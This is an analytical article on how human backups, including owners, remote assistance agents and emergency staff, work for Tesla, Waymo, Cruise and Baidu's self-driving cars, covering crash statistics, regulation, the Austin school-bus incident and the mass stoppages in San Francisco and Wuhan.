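Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, and its allies argue that the verdict would force manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. This objection would be stronger if Tesla had been typical, but NHTSA found that it was an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver, although NHTSA made that comparison after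 the 2019 crash.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they ask it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million.

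### What Tesla's safety figures compare

Tesla currently claims that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions per mile than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. The figure describes FSD supervised by an attentive owner. Even if it is correct, it does not show how safe the software would be without the owner, because every crash that a driver prevented counts in FSD's favour.

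The kind of road also affects crash rates. Imagine that people and software are equally safe, each crashing once per 2 million miles on motorways and once per 500,000 miles in cities. If the software does 80% of its miles on motorways and people do 40%, the software will have 0.8 crashes per million miles and people will have 1.4. The software will look much safer even though the two are equally safe on each kind of road.

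Tesla's reports separate highway miles from the rest, which helps, but other differences remain. Teslas are newer than the average American car and have automatic emergency braking. Their owners may be more careful or live in safer places, and they can decline to use FSD in heavy rain. It would be fairer to compare FSD with the same owners driving the same cars by hand on similar roads.

The definition of a crash can distort the result even more. NHTSA found that Tesla largely received data only on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to police. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make an equally safe fleet look more than five times as safe. Tesla also misses some severe crashes because the car has no phone signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

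Motorhead argues that the record is getting worse. In the first nine months of 2026, airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems rose 186% away from highways, to 414, and 160% on highways, to 536, compared with a year earlier. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than mileage. But the share of miles driven away from highways also rose, from 36% to 42%, so harder roads might explain part of the increase in the overall rate. These figures are reason to doubt that safety is steadily improving, but they do not show whether FSD drives more or less safely than its owners do.

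### Robotaxis: taking the monitor out

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee, whom Tesla called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. The monitor could stop the car but was poorly placed to steer it, so the arrangement was better suited to handling odd behavior at low speed than to avoiding an imminent collision. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla started a ride-hailing service soon afterwards, the employee sat behind the wheel.

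Musk predicted in July 2025 that Tesla's Robotaxi service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year. He later predicted 500 or more cars in the Austin area alone. In June 2026 the whole fleet had 59 cars in three Texas cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

Tesla then withdrew the monitors quickly. By August its Austin fleet seemed to be running without them (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Miles driven without a monitor in the car rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That is enough to reveal common faults but, as with Uber's test cars, far too few miles to estimate a death rate.

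On 3 September Tesla also began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards, some of which Tesla may have treated as inapplicable (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). In October the agency began reviewing a petition, supported by three links to video footage, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes.

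Tesla still keeps staff who can drive the service's cars remotely, and Motorhead counts five remote interventions in the latest crash records. The company has also gone back to using test drivers in new places. About two dozen Cybercabs were on the roads around Detroit in November, each with a temporary steering wheel and a person behind it, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* (2026).

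Private owners are further from being relieved of their role as the backup. Tesla said in October that customers might receive Cybercabs by the end of the year, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they would not be able to use them. The owner of a car without controls cannot act as the backup, so the car cannot be used until Tesla is willing to let it drive without one.

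### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. FSD (Supervised) would fail this test however well it drove, because its user has to monitor it, and that user would remain the driver in law. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself, and lets ministers reserve certain words for authorised vehicles.

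In a car that passes, the person in the driver's seat can become a "user-in-charge". A user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light, but is still responsible for things like insurance. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the driving. The user must stay fit to take over, so they cannot be drunk or asleep.

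The car hands over by issuing a transition demand, a request to take control within a set period. The user must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. The immunity lasts until the user takes control or the period ends. If the user does not respond, the car must still deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping. The law therefore allows for drivers as slow as the slowest in the takeover experiments.

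The Act does not set a number of seconds. An international regulation on automated lane-keeping, which Britain helped to write, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts an emergency stopping manoeuvre. At 70 mph, the car would have to drive itself safely for another 313 metres after alerting the driver. A system impaired by glare might be unable to do that, so a manufacturer would have to show that its car could detect the problem early or handle it without the user. The British government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

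## Waymo and Cruise: remote staff who advise a driverless car

Waymo's robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel, and their passengers have no duty to take over. When the software meets something it can't interpret, it can send a question to a worker in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away. The worker answers, but the car still controls its own steering and speed. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, uses this system, which the industry calls remote assistance, across its fleet. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, did the same until a crash in October 2023 took its driverless cars off the road.

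The remote worker is an operator on call. Level 4 cars like these must be able to stop safely even if nobody answers, so the worker's main task is to keep them from getting stuck. A worker's wrong answer can also create danger. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a car correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it while children were boarding because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

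Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Their replies differ even on what the job resembles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the remote staff of Aurora, which now runs driverless trucks, to dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents assist a car only when it requests help.

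### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a lorry that has stopped in its lane. The car should wait if the lorry is waiting in traffic, but go round if it is unloading. The car slows or stops and sends a request. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software may send one as an extra check even when it could proceed with confidence. Waymo's system then assigns the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question.

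The agent sees live views from the car's cameras. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, staff can also see the car's planned next move. The car's software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies.

If the agent does reply, they may answer yes or no, or suggest a path around the lorry. The software checks a suggested path against what the sensors currently detect and can reject it or wait. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Afterwards, the agent returns to a pool to await a request from another car. Agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. If the connection drops, the car is supposed to find somewhere to pull over.

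In remote driving, by contrast, a distant worker directly controls the vehicle's steering and speed. Tesla permits this as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets them, for example, move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. With it, a specially trained agent could prompt a car stranded beside the hard shoulder of a fast road to creep off the road at 2 mph, with the steering held at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

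Network delay matters much more for remote driving. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about 4 metres in that time, so the remote driver sees the view from about 4 metres behind the car's current position. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the distance is 1.3 metres.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that roughly 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A team based only in the United States handles the most complex tasks, such as dealing with the police after a collision. At that ratio, agents cannot keep up if hundreds of cars need help at once, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

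*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the inquiry, compares the one-way delays in sending information between car and worker.

| Company | Usual delay, in milliseconds | Worst case, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
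| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey criticises Waymo, the only one of the seven with overseas staff, for the longer delay to the Philippines and for accepting Philippine driving licences. The licences are a reasonable concern, since many of the questions agents answer are about traffic rules, which differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in the road rules where its cars drive. The extra tenth of a second of delay matters less, because an agent needs seconds to look at the scene and respond.

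A bigger difficulty is that the agent has little time to understand the scene. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to prepare, whereas a remote agent joins a car in the middle of a situation and leaves almost immediately afterward. But the agent doesn't have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens, as Vasquez had to in Uber's test car. The work resembles answering a series of short exam questions. At Waymo, an agent who gives a wrong answer loses their certification until they have retrained.

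All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often a person has to step in, known as the intervention rate. Waymo called it a trade secret and added that requests per mile had fallen substantially. May Mobility argued that companies measure interventions differently, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Companies could address that concern by publishing their definitions with the numbers, so it is a poor reason to withhold both.

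Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how often its remote agents can answer requests from cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were then covering about 4 million miles a week on 400,000 rides, so the agents could spend at most 106 seconds on an average ride, or about 11 seconds per mile. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer one roughly every three miles. The true rate must be lower because agents also spend time waiting and doing other work, but people outside the company can't tell how much lower.

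Cruise provides one of the few figures for comparison. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff assisted its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The upper limit on assistance calculated from Waymo's staffing is too high to show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

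### The school bus in Austin

Waymo describes its agents' role as "advice, not control". They don't watch the cars, they can't steer or brake, and the software can reject what they suggest. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving, and Waymo says it passed. The description is accurate for steering and braking, but an agent's advice can still decide what a car does, as it did in Austin.

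Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses there since the start of the school year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the problem to an August 2025 software release. The cars were designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

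The Austin school district counted 19 violations. In one, a car started moving again while a student was crossing in front of it. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the fix. At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

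The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus, so the Waymo did no worse than the traffic around it. But the human fail-safe failed badly, because the person who was there to resolve the uncertainty introduced the error. The software had already done the right thing, and the car would have stayed within the law if it had waited for the arms to fold back.

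In his report, Markey asks whether the agent lacked an American licence or was looking at outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, so this was not an overseas worker. The images may have been outdated, but a delay of 150 milliseconds would not hide a bus that had been standing there while four cars went by. Perhaps the lights were hard to see on the screen, or the agent misread the question or answered in a hurry. As of September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and had not explained the agent's answer.

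### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe guidance. He is right that what happened in Austin casts doubt on this, although the claim may still be true of some kinds of advice.

The software can check a suggested path itself. If an agent draws a route through a cyclist, the sensors detect the cyclist and the car waits. An answer to a factual question is much harder to check, because the software requests help when its own reading is uncertain. Requesting help would have little point if the software overruled every answer that conflicted with an uncertain reading. The safeguard therefore protects better against collisions, which the car can detect well without help, than against mistakes about what a sign, a signal or a stop arm means.

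At a school bus, a wrong "no" is also more dangerous than a wrong "yes," because it can put the car in the path of a child rather than just make it wait a little longer than necessary. The software could allow for this by requiring two agents to agree before the car passes anything that might be a loading school bus. Waymo has not said whether it has added such a rule.

Waymo says that before every software release it tests whether its cars can refuse unsafe paths, but it publishes neither the results nor how often cars refuse advice on the road. One wrong answer in Austin can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a wrong answer can go uncaught even when children's safety depends on it.

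In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's fix for school-bus violations had worked, because most of the violations the regulator had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator kept the total confidential and that a query is not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no school-bus citations since March. The number of later violations that followed an agent's answer is not public, so it is impossible to say whether the Austin incident was isolated or one of a series.

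### Cruise: a car that moved before anyone could answer

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before it stopped. Then it started moving again with her trapped underneath, dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped for good. She survived with severe injuries.

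Cruise explained the second movement in its recall filing the following month. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over out of traffic. Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise hired, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. They concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

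No remote worker could realistically have prevented this. A car that accelerates steadily from rest to 7.7 mph covers 20 feet in about three and a half seconds. In that time an agent would have had to receive the alert, open the video, work out that someone was under the car and order the car to stay put. The Cruise car did not wait for an agent's answer, unlike the Austin car, which waited and got a wrong one.

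Cruise could have kept the car still after any impact with a person until someone had checked, although a car that always stays where it is can also cause harm, for instance by blocking a fast lane. Companies still face this choice. Waymo told Markey that its cars alert staff to a collision in about a tenth of a second but are designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". Whether that is safe depends on how well the car can detect a person underneath it.

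Cruise's service ended because of how the company handled the regulators. Its first public statements described the other driver's part and the robotaxi's braking but left out the dragging. In meetings with officials the next day, staff tried to play the full video but never mentioned the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a bad internet connection had interrupted the video in some of the meetings and that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

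California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Vogt resigned in November. A year later Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars.

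### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

An operator on call can help only if the system sends a request, and a car that hasn't detected a problem doesn't send one. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs, and on a single day seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones. The software had either failed to recognise the closure or given priority to avoiding another hazard.

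Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. The remedy also let remote staff do more to help once a car had entered a construction zone, which moved them closer to the rescuer's role. But a car that failed to recognise a construction zone still could not request help before entering it.

Despite the remedy, eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closures, and that days later three more drove into a coned-off section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

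The next day another Waymo came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being baffled by a traffic break the first time but slowing down anyway, as most drivers would. The Waymo tried to get past, briefly using the hard shoulder, until the police blocked it, acting as the human fail-safe without having been hired or trained for that.

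California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November. The DMV called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. Waymo had been offering freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

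On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic, because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had already corrected the hand-signal fault with software but had no fix for the freeway fault other than keeping its cars off freeways.

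It is not publicly known whether remote staff advised any of these cars. They may have played no part, since a car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds and could be well inside a closure before anyone looked at the video. Remote staff have more time to respond to hand signals, because the car is usually stopped or moving slowly. They could probably understand an officer's raised palm from the video, if the software had detected the officer and sent them a question.

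A human driver who misreads a row of cones puts one car among the road workers. Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, others that arrive that night are likely to do the same, which may explain the clusters. Both NATS flight-plan computers failed because of the same weakness.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo still has a strong record on injuries. It told Markey that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over their first 127 million driverless miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports a later analysis of more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer crashes causing injuries of any severity.

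The method is to divide Waymo's crashes by its miles and compare the result with a rate for human drivers, calculated from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same places. In an earlier study covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) left out freeways and adjusted for robotaxis concentrating in the busier parts of a city. This is a much fairer comparison than one between Tesla's airbag crashes and every crash the police record. Waymo also leaves the crash descriptions in its reports to NHTSA unredacted, so outsiders can check some of the work.

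Companies have to report even minor robotaxi crashes, while human drivers often settle theirs without calling the police. Waymo's researchers therefore raised the human injury rate, using a NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. If the 82% figure includes the same adjustment, removing it would still leave Waymo 74% below the human rate, so the adjustment alone can't explain the difference.

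Other limits of the comparison are harder to remove. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. Deaths are still too rare to compare, since human drivers would be involved in only about three over 270 million miles. Individual cases also remain open, including NHTSA's investigation of a Waymo that struck and injured a child near a school in January 2026.

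Waymo's figures reflect cars and remote staff working together, just as Tesla's reflect its software and an attentive owner. Waymo's staff probably contribute much less to the result than Tesla owners do, because they can't brake in the last second before a crash as an owner can. Removing them would probably leave more cars stuck in the road but have less effect on how often the cars hit people. Only Waymo has the data to test this.

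An injury rate also leaves out dangerous acts that hurt nobody. The Austin car's pass and the 11 closed-lane entries in October and November did not raise Waymo's rate, because no child stepped out and no road worker was in the way. So Waymo can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have a fault that regulators are right to treat as urgent.

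## San Francisco and Wuhan: when a whole robotaxi fleet stops

Injury rates also leave out the harm that robotaxis can cause by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent its remote staff more requests than they could answer. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. A level 4 car is supposed to stop when it cannot continue safely. One stopped car is usually just a nuisance, but dozens can block buses, ambulances and each other.

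### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Fortune reported that a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, asked Waymo to explain what its cars had done. In a filing on 30 January, Waymo (2026) replied that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Two weeks later, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gave the city's account, which the agency prepared with the police, fire and emergency management departments.

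| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Signals start to go dark, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo to make room for more crews | City |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because of power cuts at its own sites | Waymo |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for remote assistance rise far above normal | Waymo |
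| 5:14 pm | An ambulance gets a call, and a stopped Waymo blocks its route | City |
| 5:32 pm | Fire crews get a call to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo blocks one of them | City |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports of driverless cars causing trouble reach their peak | City |

At 5:28 pm, city staff first called Waymo's hotline for emergency services about the blocked ambulance. At 5:55 they called again to ask when someone would come for the car. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and the city did not report what happened to the patient.

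At 5:32, the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area of the fire near Grant Avenue, and it sent another five minutes later. Dispatchers called the hotline at 5:43 to get the Waymo moved, and one was still on hold at 5:53.

Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. Even the shorter calls were long for dispatchers who were also handling 3,978 emergency calls that day instead of the usual 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly, and had already had to do so in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

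### Where the two accounts differ

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. Someone had to fetch the car in the remaining cases. The stops averaged about two per car, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and from SFCTA, the county transport authority, is a count of stops rather than cars.

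The 96% figure doesn't account for how long the stops lasted, so a car that waited three minutes for an answer and one that waited an hour would both count as having driven on. Waymo treats the length and location of individual stops as confidential, and its representatives later declined to tell the city's supervisors (its elected legislators) how long the cars had obstructed traffic. But the total probably overstates the problem. As Waymo points out, it includes cars that were stuck in traffic, and the power cut had caused heavy congestion.

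The accounts conflict more directly over who cleared the cars. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. The city documented at least four such incidents and believes there were more, because crews prioritize responding to an emergency over recording what they did. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff and tow trucks had made 62 retrievals.

They also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo described the first hours as free of notable problems, but by 2:20 pm firefighters were already moving one of its cars out of the way at the fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo might not have considered one badly placed car among hundreds notable.

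Most of the city's reports came after Waymo had suspended service. This does not contradict Waymo's account, because a suspension stops new rides, but the cars still have to park or drive back to their depots through the same dark intersections.

San Francisco found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. But the city acknowledged that it keeps these records to send help where people need it, and that it could not separate the robotaxis' effect on traffic from that of the power cut.

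### Too many questions at once

The cars could cross dark junctions because Waymo designed them to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo blog post quoted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith. In some cases, though, the software requests confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding, and the car waits at the junction until someone answers. On an ordinary day few signals fail and an answer comes within seconds, so the check causes little delay, but in a blackout every dark junction can trigger a request.

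Waymo has not explained why the surge came around 5 pm, about five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set a few minutes before five that day, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the software to judge. Heavier evening traffic could have had the same effect.

An example with invented rates shows how fast such a queue can grow. Suppose that 70 agents are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute. After five minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait more than two minutes.

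This growth would eventually slow, because a waiting car does not send another request. Suppose the 200 requests a minute come from 829 moving cars, so that each car sends one about every four minutes. Once 249 cars are waiting, the 580 still moving send only 140 requests a minute. The agents can just keep up with that, so the queue stops growing. The table shows where the queue would settle if agents needed more time for each request.

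| Time per request | Requests cleared per minute | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 140 | 580 | 249 | 1.8 minutes |
| 45 seconds | 93 | 387 | 442 | 4.7 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 290 | 539 | 7.7 minutes |

When agents take twice as long, each car waits more than four times as long. Agents could easily slow down in a real blackout, when they are looking at unlit junctions full of confused drivers.

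The example also leaves out cars that block one another, which Smith noticed in images from that evening. If the first car in a line is waiting for an answer, answering the second car doesn't get it moving. Smith suspected that the industry sorts and assigns requests poorly when there are too many, and that this can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Writing before Waymo had given its full account, he also considered whether the cars had lost their connection or rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's filing supports the simpler explanation of a backlog.

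A company would have trouble spotting this weakness on ordinary days. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3,000 cars each request help once an hour, independently of one another. That makes an average of 50 requests a minute. Because the requests are independent, the count typically varies by about the square root of the average, here seven, and would exceed 80 in only a minute or two each month. A manager whose agents can handle 140 requests a minute would conclude that the company has staff to spare.

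That conclusion depends on the requests being independent, so the calculation no longer applies when one power cut causes them all. NATS had the same problem with its backup computer, which failed on the same flight plan as the main one.

The blackout also strained the rest of the backup. Waymo's sites lost power, and its hotline could not keep up. The fire department, whose crews ended up moving cars, received 801 calls in 24 hours instead of its usual 507.

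Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure". He saw no sign that the cars' software had failed and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

The timeline supports him on the delay. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend service after requests surged, and an earlier decision would have left fewer cars on the streets during the worst two hours. But management and software are harder to separate. Waymo's engineers had designed the cars to wait at the junction for an answer, so the cars blocked roads when there were too few agents to respond.

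### Waymo's fixes and the July gridlock

Waymo can now tell its cars that an area is blacked out, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in these requests, so that staff can respond sooner. Reducing the requests is probably the more valuable change. In the invented example, halving them to 100 a minute would give the 70 agents time to spare, while achieving the same through hiring would take dozens of extra staff.

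At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised to the city's supervisors. They said the company had updated the software across its fleet, given hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, said Waymo could add agents to meet demand. But the company would not say how many staff it had added for surges, or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. Such a feed might have kept a car away from the fire near Grant Avenue. The day before the hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

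The next mass stoppage in San Francisco had a different cause. On the night of 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes angry drivers who got out to shout at cars that had not moved for up to 20 minutes and found nobody at the wheel. Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars. Nobody was hurt. Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state about what could be done, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

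The December fixes helped little here because dead signals were not the problem. Remote agents could not do much either, since a car with an empty battery cannot follow their advice. Someone has to come with a tow truck and get through the same traffic.

Waymo could have avoided some of this by sending cars home while they still had enough charge, or by keeping most of them away from the crowd. The December failure was more excusable than the July one, because the substation fire came without warning, while the date of the fireworks was known in advance.

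### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that Apollo Go cars were blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said there were at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary cars.

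Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes how one passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stranded when his car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Lu called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. Apollo Go offered two free rides and 40 yuan (about $6) in vouchers as compensation.

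Another passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds, heard that there was a network fault and got out. But one told reporters that the system kept cutting off emergency calls from the car, and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). An emergency button works only if enough people are available to answer it, and Apollo Go's emergency line, like Waymo's hotline, seems to have been staffed for a day when only a few cars got stuck.

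Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Lu's experience fits this theory, since the car could evidently still drive once the SOS system responded. The ifeng commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the cars lost contact with the central computers and then followed a rule to stop where they were. Neither Baidu nor the authorities have publicly confirmed this.

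If Zhu is right, the two cities need different remedies. Waymo's agents could reach their cars but were too few, so more agents or fewer requests from the cars would have helped. A car that has lost its connection has to get out of the way by itself, because agents can't reach it, however many there are.

### The permit freeze and Baidu's silence

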